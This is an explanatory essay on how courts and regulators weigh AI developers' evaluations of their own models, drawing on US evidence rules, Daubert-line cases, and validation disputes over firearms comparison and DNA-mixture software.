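# When Courts and Regulators Should Trust AI Developers' Evaluations of Their Own Models

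## What a developer-run evaluation is, and what the law asks of evidence

A developer-run evaluation is a test of an AI model that its developer designs, runs or pays for, including tests by outside experts it hires. Developers run these tests during training, before a release and after something has gone wrong. Many results stay inside the company, while others appear in launch announcements, advertisements and filings with regulators. A company may also offer results in a lawsuit as proof that its model is accurate or safe, or that it does not reproduce the books and articles in its training data.

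The people who receive these results rarely know as much about the model as the company does, and the company has a stake in the outcome, but that alone does not make a result wrong. Courts and agencies relied on tests by interested parties long before AI and have developed rules for doing so. Much of the relevant law is American. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts, and many states have copied them.

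### What lies behind a reported number

Suppose a company says its chatbot refuses 99 percent of requests for help writing malicious software. Its staff typed in 2,000 such requests, and the chatbot complied with 20. Nearly any evaluation has the same parts.

A developer's claim is usually broader than the test behind it. A customer who reads "refuses 99 percent" will probably take it to mean that criminals get little out of the chatbot. The staff may have tested the model, meaning the trained network alone, or the system, meaning the product around it with its filters, refusals and search. If a separate filter caught most of the requests, the 99 percent describes the system and gives no assurance to a business that rents the model alone to build its own product. The figure also gives no assurance to a customer who uses a later version, since an update can change behavior unintentionally.

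The test items are the 2,000 requests. If the staff wrote them all as blunt demands, the result applies only to blunt demands. Elicitation, the effort and technique a tester uses to bring out what a model can do, makes a large difference to the result. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time. If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. With a hundred tries, the chance would be 63 percent. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, and some requests will never work, but a reader still needs to know that the staff tried each request only once.

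The scoring rule also affects the result. A chatbot might decline a request but then explain, in general terms, how malicious software hides itself. If the graders found 100 such answers among the supposed refusals and counted them as failures, the failure rate would rise from 1 percent to 6 percent, even though the chatbot's answers had not changed. The reported rate is also uncertain, since 20 failures in 2,000 are consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That range accounts only for chance in which items were drawn. The choice of version, elicitation and scoring can change the result much more, as it does in tests of memorization, which measure how much training data someone could reconstruct from a model.

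It also matters why the company ran the test. A developer deciding whether to release a model has some reason to want the truth, because a bad release costs money. A test that the company's lawyers order after a complaint has arrived is meant to help win the case, and the lawyers can commission several tests and use the most favorable one. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert who will testify must disclose the data behind the opinion, but the other side ordinarily cannot find out what a consulting expert who will not testify has found. A judge may therefore see a favorable result without learning that other tests went badly.

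The line between the two kinds of test is blurry, though. A benchmark score that a company publishes on release day comes out of ordinary business but is also marketing. And a test made for a lawsuit has one advantage, because its designers can aim it at the exact question in dispute, while a routine test may have measured a related but different one.

### The judge as gatekeeper

Evidence law separates admissibility, which is whether the judge or jury may consider a piece of evidence, from weight, which is how much the evidence should count once admitted. The judge decides admissibility. The party that offers the evidence, called its proponent, has to show that it meets the rules.

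The main rule for expert testimony is Rule 702. As amended in December 2023, it requires the proponent to demonstrate that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The Supreme Court had already adopted this standard of proof for preliminary questions of this kind in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), but the rule's text did not state it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the federal judiciary's drafting panel for these rules, explains that many courts and litigants had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, an approach that lets a doubtful test go to the jury and leaves the other side to attack it there. Under the amended rule, a judge who is unsure whether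 a developer's method is reliable should exclude testimony based on it. The proponent must show that the result was probably reached in a sound way, but does not have to prove that it is correct.

The legal meaning of "reliable" comes largely from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects that two families blamed on Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Under the older federal test, a scientific method had to be generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court replaced that test with a broader inquiry by the judge, though some state courts still use general acceptance. The Court listed what are now called the Daubert factors: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether its field generally accepts it. The list is a guide,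 and a judge can admit evidence from a method that fails on one factor.

In an AI evaluation, the test's error rate is easy to confuse with the model's failure rate, which is the 1 percent in the chatbot example. The test's error rate covers how often the graders mislabel an answer and how much the result changes when another team repeats the work. A company can report a failure rate to two decimal places without having any estimate of the test's error rate. Forensic scientists look for the test's error rate when they ask about foundational validity, meaning proof from empirical studies that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate at a known rate.

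Two later Supreme Court cases extended *Daubert*, and both are relevant to developers' tests. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals in the transformers he had worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumors after being injected with massive doses. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony, and wrote that a court may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered." Even if the mouse studies were sound, they were too far from the case of an adult man with much smaller exposure. There is the same kind of gap when a developer's staff test only blunt requests and its expert then testifies that the chatbot is safe against determined criminals.

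*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a fatal accident after a tire blew out on a minivan. The plaintiffs' expert had inspected the tire by sight and touch and concluded that a defect caused the failure. The Court held that a judge's gatekeeping duty covers technical and experience-based expertise as well as science, so an engineer who evaluates models cannot avoid scrutiny by calling the work a craft. The Court also focused on whether this expert could reliably use his method to reach this conclusion about this tire, more than on whether the method was reasonable in general. The equivalent for AI is validity as applied, meaning whether the tester properly used a sound method on the version, and under the conditions, that the case is about.

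*Daubert* went back to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, whose 1995 decision is the main authority on research done for litigation. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that "one very significant fact" is whether experts are testifying about research they did independently of the lawsuit or developed their opinions expressly to testify. He reasoned that independent research has usually had to satisfy funders and colleagues, and that it began before anyone knew which answer would help a litigant. Research done for a lawsuit can still be admitted, but its proponent needs other objective support, such as peer review, or a precise explanation of the method that cites some outside source. The Bendectin experts had not published their reanalyses of other people's data, and the court excluded their testimony.

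An AI developer's test run before the dispute satisfies the part of Kozinski's reasoning about timing. But it may not satisfy the rest, because a company's own product test need not satisfy any outside funder or referee, and the company wanted a good result from the start. Kozinski also acknowledged in a footnote that the courtroom is a principal place of work for some fields, including fingerprint and DNA analysis, so a link to litigation counts less against them.

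### Who offers the result

Hearsay is another obstacle besides Rule 702. It is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom and that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. A written evaluation report fits that description, but whether the hearsay rule keeps it out depends heavily on which side offers it.

Suppose the plaintiff in a suit over the invented chatbot obtains an internal memo in which the company's staff found that the chatbot complied with 12 percent of disguised requests. The plaintiff can usually show the jury the memo, because Rule 801(d)(2) exempts an opposing party's own statements, including employees' statements about matters within their jobs, from the definition of hearsay. The rationale is that a company has little ground to object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. Courts also tend to excuse such statements from the limits on opinion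 testimony, so the plaintiff may not have to show that the memo's author was an expert.

If the company offers its own report of the 99 percent, the exemption does not apply, and the company needs another basis for admitting the report. The obvious one is the business records exception in Rule 803(6). It covers a record that someone with knowledge made at or near the time, if the company keeps such records in the course of a regular activity and makes them as a regular practice. Results from a standard battery of tests that staff run before every release have a fair chance of qualifying, but a one-off study is less likely to. Even a routine record does not qualify if the other side shows that its source or the circumstances of its preparation indicate a lack of trustworthiness.

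In the classic case, *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train's engineer gave a statement to a railroad official after a collision at a crossing, then died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement as a business record. Although the railroad took such statements routinely, the Supreme Court excluded this one because the "primary utility" of such accident reports "is in litigating, not in railroading." A company that starts testing for regurgitation (output that reproduces training data) in the week after a copyright complaint arrives will likewise have trouble arguing that the results are ordinary business records.

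There are ways around the hearsay rule. The employee who ran the test can testify and face cross-examination, with Rule 702 applying to any expert opinion. A hired expert can rely on the company's report under Rule 703 if experts in the field reasonably rely on such material, though the rule strictly limits how much of the report the expert may disclose to the jury. This option has narrowed in criminal cases. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that an expert who disclosed another analyst's findings to the jury had violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses, and the Advisory Committee's survey found lower courts split on whether an expert may even rely on such a report. A company can also offer a test result for a purpose other than proving it true, such as showing that executives had read a reassuring result and acted in good faith.

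Rule 104(a) provides another exception that is important in practice. Judges deciding whether evidence is admissible are not bound by the evidence rules, except those on privilege. A judge may therefore rely on a developer's validation study when ruling that a method is reliable, even if the study could not be shown to a jury.

### Output of a machine, and reports about a machine

The hearsay rule applies to statements by people. That includes an evaluation report, because employees wrote it, but not a chatbot's raw answers, which American evidence law does not fully cover. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. An expert who relies on an AI tool must show under Rule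 702 that the tool is reliable, but it is not clear that anyone must do so when a lay witness merely reads out the tool's answer.

Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close that gap. In its original form, a party offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert would have had to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human witness would have counted as expert testimony. The committee's examples include a program that compares two works of art for similarity and a facial recognition match presented by someone who only ran the software. The rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

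Rule 707 would therefore cover a machine's conclusions about the case, but not a developer's report on how well its machine works. Such a report would be admitted, if at all, under the rules on experts and hearsay. Rule 707 would still affect these reports, because the party offering the machine's output has to prove that the machine is reliable, and the developer's evaluation is often the most readily available proof. The distinction is less clear when a company uses one AI model to grade another's answers, as companies often do. If the company offered those grades without an expert, they would arguably be machine output themselves.

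The rule has met resistance. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) voted on May 2, 2025 to recommend publishing it for comment. The law firm Proskauer records the vote as eight to one, with the Justice Department dissenting. The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting panels, agreed in June, and the comment period ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026. The advisory committee received more than 70 written comments, according to the papers for its May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), and took testimony at two hearings. Lawyers at the first hearing were skeptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

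The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected to the proposed rule because it feared that "machine-generated" would cover geolocation data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 was already sufficient and that the proposed rule addressed a speculative future need. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

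On May 7, 2026 the committee decided to study the rule further instead of advancing it, and also redrafted it. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence", obliges the proponent to give notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, and the draft note mentions "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error." The note also lists what a judge should usually consider, including whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether entities independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it, for instance through research licenses that are meaningfully available. The note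 has no legal force, but it is the closest that federal rulemakers have come to saying what they would want from a developer's test.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. An October conference was supposed to help decide whether the rule was needed. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defense lawyers, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to also ask whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule. Rule 707 remains a draft, and the project seems to be losing momentum. Law360's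 *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it. Bellin would drop Rule 707's approach and extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would exclude some and admit others under the existing exceptions.

### Why outsiders often cannot repeat the test

All these rules assume that the other side can challenge the evidence. The normal way to check a doubtful experiment is to run it again, but with AI models that is often impossible. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) identify seven things that developers tend to have and their opponents tend to lack: access to the model, its data, its documentation and its logs, as well as expertise, computing power and infrastructure.

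To repeat the chatbot test, an outsider would need the same version in the same configuration. The public product may have different filters from the one the staff tested, and the developer may since have updated or retired the model. Because answers vary from one attempt to the next, a serious check of 2,000 requests at 100 tries each would mean paying for and grading 200,000 answers. Few people can design such a check, and many of them work for AI companies. If the defendant is a hospital or an employer that bought the software, the developer is not a party to the case, and nonparties have stronger protection against orders to hand over evidence.

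A court can order access to a model, but Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" that tends to arise in these disputes. The developer objects that the other side has not shown why it needs the model, or invokes trade secrets, user privacy or expense, but the other side cannot show why it needs the model without first examining it. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures. Those disputes concern one program, and reading source code is more intrusive than running a test, so the figure may overstate how often a court would refuse a narrower demand.

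A court can treat a developer's existing studies as a reason to refuse access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged the use of COMPAS at his sentencing. COMPAS is a proprietary program that scores the risk that a person will reoffend, and he could not examine how it computed the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no violation of due process, partly because he could check the answers and criminal history that went into the program, and partly because earlier validation studies had found it reasonably accurate. The court did require such scores to carry a written warning, including that no study had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. In effect, the court admitted the score and let doubts about it affect only how much weight it received, though the defendant had little information to support those doubts.

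Cen and colleagues think the impasse is partly avoidable, because one form of access can often substitute for another. A party that cannot see a model's internals may learn nearly as much if it can query the model and has enough computing power and a set of user logs. That looks right for questions such as how often a chatbot complies with a request, but it helps less when the version in dispute is no longer available.

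### Regulators

Regulators start from a different position. They usually have no gate like Rule 702. Even in formal hearings, the US Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies receive any oral or documentary evidence, with a policy of excluding only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. An official can read a developer's evaluation, think little of it and put it in the file anyway, so nearly everything turns on weight. (Some courts work in a similar way. German civil judges, who sit without juries, weigh evidence freely.)

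Regulators instead have power over the company. A judge mostly sees what the parties bring, whereas an agency can ask for more. The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and written answers before suing anyone, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The Food and Drug Administration can inspect the sites where a drug maker ran its trials. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, run its own evaluation, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Because a company can be penalized for a false report to a regulator, it has more reason to be careful there than in a press release.

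These powers can overcome most of the barriers that stop a private litigant, if the agency has the staff and technical skill to use them and the company kept the records. But an agency that sues a company in federal court still needs admissible evidence, like any other plaintiff, and its experts must satisfy Rule 702.

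## Firearms comparison: how an error rate depends on the scoring

Judges have already dealt with a method whose practitioners vouched for it for decades before anyone properly measured its error rate. In firearms comparison, an examiner, often from a police laboratory, says whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case from a crime scene. Scientists who criticized the method specified what a validation study should look like. The studies that followed raised another problem, because the same set of answers can give an error rate of 1 percent or 35 percent depending on how they are scored.

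A gun's barrel and firing mechanism leave marks on ammunition. Some marks, such as the number of grooves, are common to every gun of a model, and others come from a factory tool and may be shared by a whole batch of guns. The examiner uses a microscope to look for marks left by random imperfections in a single gun. Under the rules of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the examiner can report an identification, an elimination or one of three grades of inconclusive, or can call an item unsuitable. An identification requires agreement so close that a match with another gun would be a "practical impossibility." AFTE does not say how many matching marks that takes and acknowledges that the judgment is subjective.

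### What PCAST asked for

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report by the National Research Council of the US National Academies, concluded that "sufficient studies have not been done to understand the reliability and repeatability" of firearms comparison. That same year, the chief of the FBI's firearms unit wrote that a qualified examiner would "rarely if ever" declare a false match.

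In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, set exact standards for two kinds of validity. Foundational validity, which PCAST meant to correspond to Rule 702's requirement of a reliable method, requires empirical studies showing that a method is "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate, at levels that have been measured" and that are "appropriate to the intended application." Validity as applied, which it meant to correspond to the rule's requirement of a reliable application, means that "the method has been reliably applied in practice." A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result again, and reproducible if different examiners agree. Examiners can agree and all be wrong, so researchers must measure accuracy separately, on samples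 whose true source they know.

Nobody can check an examiner's judgment step by step, so PCAST asked for black-box studies. In these, many examiners each make many independent comparisons, and the researchers count the mistakes without asking how the examiners reached their answers. The samples should resemble those in real cases, and the researchers should choose their method of analysis in advance and release their data. People with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the study, and separate groups should reach similar results.

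PCAST did not accept experience as a substitute for testing. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of one mistake in that many identifications. PCAST pointed out that this assumes every mistake had been discovered. An AI developer that cites a lack of user complaints makes the same assumption.

Most of the firearms studies failed these criteria, often because of their design. In a closed-set study, the gun that fired each bullet is always among the choices, so an examiner can score perfectly by picking the closest match. Across four such studies, examiners gave 10,230 answers and made two false matches. A study in Miami-Dade left out the right gun for two of its 15 samples. On those two, examiners made four false matches in 192 definite answers, or 2.1 percent, roughly a hundred times the closed-set rate.

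### Three ways to count

PCAST found one properly designed study, *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (2014). Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues ran it at the Ames Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory in Iowa, with Defense Department funding. They used 25 new Ruger pistols of the same model and one type of ammunition. Each of 218 examiners received 15 sets by mail. Each set had three cartridge cases from a known gun and a fourth to compare with them. The fourth came from the same gun in five sets and from a different gun in ten, but the examiners did not know the split.

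That makes 2,180 different-source comparisons, of which examiners left two blank. In the other 2,178 they gave 1,421 correct eliminations, 735 inconclusive answers and 22 false matches. There are three ways to turn those counts into an error rate:

- Of all answers: 22 / 2,178 = 1.0 percent.
- Of definite answers only: 22 / (22 + 1,421) = 1.5 percent.
- With inconclusive answers as errors: (22 + 735) / 2,178 = 34.8 percent.

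Baldwin and colleagues used the first. They did not count an inconclusive answer as an error, because AFTE's rules allow one when the marks are insufficient. Their choice can also be defended statistically, since a juror who hears that an examiner declared a match needs to know how often examiners declare one when the gun is the wrong one. In this study, they did so 22 times in 2,178 comparisons.

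PCAST preferred the second calculation, which excludes inconclusive results, because the evidence against a defendant is normally a definite answer. It gave the example of a method with 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. The first calculation gives an error rate of 1 percent, although every definite answer was wrong. The second is also safer if examiners are more cautious in a test than in their daily work. If the examiners had given definite answers on the 735 inconclusive comparisons and been wrong on only 3 percent of them, the number of false matches would have doubled.

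Those who prefer the third calculation point out that every comparison had a correct answer, and an examiner who answered "inconclusive" did not give it. Poor marks on the cartridge cases cannot explain most of the inconclusive answers in this study. Examiners judged only 2.3 percent of the known cartridge cases unsuitable for comparison, and they answered "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 same-source comparisons. Inconclusive answers were about 33 times as common when the cartridge cases came from different guns. An inconclusive answer is therefore evidence in an innocent suspect's favor, but a jury that doesn't know about this difference may think it is neutral.

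Still, much of the 34.8 percent seems to reflect laboratory rules. Forty-five examiners called all ten of their different-source comparisons inconclusive, which accounts for 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers, while 96 examiners never answered "inconclusive" in those comparisons. Some participants said they could not report an elimination when all the guns were the same model, so "inconclusive" was the closest they could come to "no match." The 34.8 percent figure therefore shows how often examiners fail to clear the wrong gun, but it is a poor estimate of how often they implicate it.

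The FBI then paid for a larger study at the same laboratory, which Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*. The 173 examiners compared both bullets and cartridge cases, from pistols and ammunition that the researchers chose to be difficult. About a third of the sets were true matches, and the proportion varied so that examiners could not guess it. The first round gave these results for different-source comparisons:

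| Test | False matches | Inconclusive | Eliminations | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, definite answers | Error rate, inconclusives as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, cartridge cases | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, bullets | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |

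Bullet comparison has the lowest error rate of the three when all answers count, and the highest under either of the other scoring methods. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, by Guyll, Madon and colleagues, describes a similar effect of scoring among 228 examiners. Examiners were right about different-source pairs more than 99 percent of the time when they gave a definite answer, but only 63.5 percent of the time when inconclusive answers also counted.

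The FBI had an obvious interest in the second study. FBI staff co-wrote it and fired the test ammunition, although the researchers excluded FBI examiners as participants and kept the people who dealt with participants apart from those who scored the answers. Chumbley and colleagues also published the full counts, which protects readers most because critics can use them to recalculate the error rate. Critics cannot do this when a developer publishes only a percentage.

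### Who took the test

All the examiners were volunteers, who may not be representative of the discipline even when a study is well designed, and not all of them finished. Baldwin and colleagues sent materials to 284 people and heard back from 218. If the other 66 had made false matches in 5 percent of their comparisons, the overall rate would have risen from 1.0 to 1.9 percent. In the second study, some volunteers withdrew before opening a packet, and the researchers set aside answers that were blank, unclear or "unsuitable." *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), a statistical critique, objects that many researchers assume they can state an error rate for the whole discipline once they have met PCAST's main design criteria.

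The examiners also knew they were taking a test, so they may have worked more carefully than usual, or chosen "inconclusive" because it carried no penalty. PCAST warned that, for this reason, error rates might be higher in real fingerprint cases than in studies. Chumbley and colleagues expect lower error rates in real firearms cases, because their test samples were unusually hard. Examiners in both Ames studies were also told not to use their laboratories' peer review, which might catch some mistakes. Settling the question would require mixing test samples into ordinary casework without the examiners' knowledge.

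Even a representative group would leave some uncertainty due to chance. PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper 95 percent confidence bound, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the data. A study with no errors in 100 independent tests has an upper bound of 3 percent, and one with no errors in 10 has an upper bound of 26 percent. For the first Ames study, PCAST estimated an error rate of 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46.

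Standard formulas for these bounds assume that every examiner is equally likely to err, but five people made 20 of the 22 false matches in the first study. They were wrong in about 40 percent of their different-source comparisons, compared with about 0.1 percent for the other 213 examiners. Baldwin and colleagues therefore used a model that lets the rate vary between examiners, which gave a range of 0.4 to 2.3 percent. A standard formula would have put the top of the range near 1.5 percent. The average is also a poor guide to the error rate of the examiner in a particular case, which is why PCAST asked for rigorous proficiency tests of individual examiners as part of validity as applied.

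### The replies to PCAST

PCAST concluded in 2016 that firearms comparison fell short of foundational validity because only one well-designed study supported it. It left admissibility to the courts but said any examiner who testified should report the measured error rates.

Examiners rejected the finding that only one study counted. The Justice Department published its own reply in 2021, after several courts cited PCAST when limiting firearms testimony. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the department disputed PCAST's claim that these methods belong to metrology, the science of measurement. It also denied that black-box studies designed to meet a fixed list of criteria are the only way to validate a method.

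The department's objection to the list is reasonable, since a study can miss one criterion and still be informative. Its argument about metrology matters less, because an examiner who declares a match is sometimes wrong whatever field the method belongs to, and a known error rate is one of the Daubert factors. The later studies partly answer PCAST's demand for more evidence, but three of the four people who wrote the first Ames study also worked on the second, so the two studies hardly count as the work of separate groups.

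### *Abruquah v. State*

Most American courts seem to have admitted firearms testimony without much difficulty until 2008, when a National Research Council report on ballistic imaging questioned the assumptions behind the method. Some courts then began to limit how strongly an examiner could state a conclusion. In 2008, a federal judge in New York let an examiner say that a match was "more likely than not", and in 2019 another allowed testimony only that the gun could not be excluded as the source.

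Maryland's highest court examined the studies in detail in 2023, in the case of Kobina Abruquah. In 2012, police had found Abruquah's roommate shot dead in the house the two shared, and recovered a Taurus .38 revolver that Abruquah said was his. An examiner fired two test rounds from it and told the jury, without qualification, that four bullets and a fragment from the scene had come from that gun. The examiner conceded that he did not know how Taurus made the revolver or how many revolvers in the area might leave similar marks. His proficiency tests were not blind, and he knew of nobody in his laboratory who had ever failed one. The jury convicted Abruquah of murder.

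David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for Abruquah, counted inconclusive answers in the second Ames study as errors. Combining same-source and different-source sets, he put the error rate at 53 percent for bullets and 44 percent for cartridge cases, and compared this to flipping a coin. The published counts give 52 and 43 percent by this method, and they match his figures only if the answers that the researchers had set aside also count as errors. The comparison with a coin is misleading, because about 97 percent of the definite answers about bullets were correct.

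His criticism of the study's consistency was stronger. As the Maryland court recounted, examiners who unknowingly received the same non-matching bullets a second time gave the same answer 64.7 percent of the time. Two different examiners given the same bullets agreed only 30.9 percent of the time. These figures look worse because a switch between grades of inconclusive counted as disagreement, but PCAST's definition requires repeatability and reproducibility as well as accuracy.

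The court ruled four to three in *Abruquah v. State* that the examiner should not have given an unqualified opinion. Chief Justice Fader (2023) wrote for the majority that the evidence supported testimony that marks were "consistent or inconsistent" with those from a known gun, but not that this gun had fired these bullets. He called such a mismatch between evidence and opinion an "analytical gap," a phrase from *Joiner*. The court ordered a new trial because it could not rule out that the testimony had affected the verdict.

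The ruling allows the method in court but limits what the examiner can claim. A judge could treat a developer's evaluation the same way, admitting the test results but excluding a broader claim of safety. But jurors who hear "consistent" do not learn how many other guns would also be consistent, and some may take the word to mean a match.

AFTE objected that the court had overlooked the foundations of the discipline, minimized the role of jurors and given only vague guidance on what "unqualified" testimony means. Later cases have begun to clarify that guidance. A Maryland appeals court allowed an examiner to say that a single unknown firearm could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025). In July 2026 an appeals court declined to order a new trial for a man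 convicted by a jury before *Abruquah* on the kind of testimony that decision disallowed. The court held that his lawyer had been on notice that the admissibility of such testimony was disputed, according to Mealey's *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial* (2026).

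## DNA-mixture software: validation studies by the program's developers

The developers of DNA-mixture software invented and sold the method they defended in court, whereas firearms examiners mostly did neither. The developers also wrote or co-wrote many of the studies that persuaded judges to admit the method. These programs are therefore probably the closest forensic precedent for an AI developer's evaluation of its own model.

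Much of the American litigation concerns two programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, which interpret samples that contain DNA from several people, sometimes only a few skin cells from each. TrueAllele belongs to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company that Mark Perlin co-founded. John Buckleton, a forensic scientist at a New Zealand government institute, created STRmix in 2011, and its license fees support the institute.

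### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

A forensic laboratory examines about 20 places on the genome, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele. A person inherits one allele from each parent, and so has at most two at a locus. The laboratory copies the DNA at these loci and charts the copies as peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly indicates how much of that allele was in the sample.

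Five alleles at one locus mean that at least three people contributed, but the chart does not show which alleles came from the same person. Small samples are even harder to interpret because an allele may go undetected or a stray fragment may add a false one. The copying process also produces small extra peaks, called stutter, that can look like the DNA of someone who left very little.

Both programs infer the contributors' genotypes from the peak data and an assumed number of contributors, which the analyst enters. Each program proposes a genotype (a pair of alleles at each locus) and a share of the DNA for every contributor, then calculates the peaks that this combination should have produced. It compares them with the real peaks, adjusts the proposal and repeats the process many thousands of times, giving more weight to genotypes that predict the peaks well. It then compares the weighted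 genotypes with the suspect's.

The result is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed peaks if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unknown person did instead. Suppose at one locus the program gives a contributor a weight of 0.8 for genotype A and 0.2 for genotype B, and 5 percent of the population have A and 10 percent have B. For an unknown person, the weighted average of these genotype frequencies is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. A suspect with genotype A gets a ratio of 0.8 / 0.06, or about 13, and a suspect with B gets 0.2 / 0.06, or about 3. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute.

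The program multiplies the ratios across loci. With ten loci like this one, a suspect who had the favored genotype at every locus would get a combined ratio of about 178 billion. A slightly different model that split the weight evenly between the two genotypes would halve the ratio at each locus, reducing the combined ratio by a factor of 1,024, to about 173 million.

The odds that the suspect contributed depend on the other evidence as well as the ratio. If the other evidence only narrowed the field to 10 million equally likely people, a ratio of a million would still leave the odds at about ten to one against his having contributed. The ratio also doesn't show how the DNA got there, since someone's cells can reach a gun through a handshake with the person who later picks it up.

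### What validation studies can check, and what PCAST and NIST asked for

Researchers cannot check a likelihood ratio against a correct value. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for a sample, because the result depends on the analyst's assumptions and the program's model. But researchers can test a program by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether it gives high ratios for them and low ratios for everyone else.

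Validation studies can also check whether the likelihood ratios are the right size. If a program's probabilities are correct, the average ratio among non-contributors is 1. (The average weights each possible ratio by its denominator, which cancels and leaves probabilities that add up to 1.) So at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more, and a program that gave such ratios to one in 100 would be overstating the evidence. The check becomes impractical for ratios in the billions, because no study makes enough comparisons.

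In the 2016 report that faulted firearms comparison, PCAST considered these programs a major improvement on analysts' subjective judgment. But it found good evidence of reliability only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA and the total amount met the method's minimum. PCAST thought it appropriate for developers to test their own programs. It also wanted several groups with no ties to the developers to test the programs on a wide range of mixtures, and it asked for checks on whether the software correctly carried out the method.

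A 2018 journal article responded to PCAST by pooling STRmix tests from 31 laboratories, including tests of mixtures with smaller minor contributors. The laboratories had run the tests themselves, but STRmix's developers helped write the article.

When NIST released a draft of its review in June 2021, it announced that there was not enough publicly available data to assess the reliability of these methods independently. The final version was published in December 2024, after 63 sets of public comments. Butler and colleagues had found 72 published studies of such software and 20 summaries of laboratories' internal tests, but concluded that the public data still lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment. Readers often could not see the individual ratios or the contributors' genotypes.

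Several laboratories offered to let Butler and colleagues inspect their tests privately. The reviewers declined, because readers would then have to "trust the NIST authors who have looked at the laboratory data" instead of the laboratory. They did not conclude that the software is unreliable, and they call its approach the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, provided that tests on known samples of similar complexity support its use in the case at hand.

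### Different ratios from the same sample

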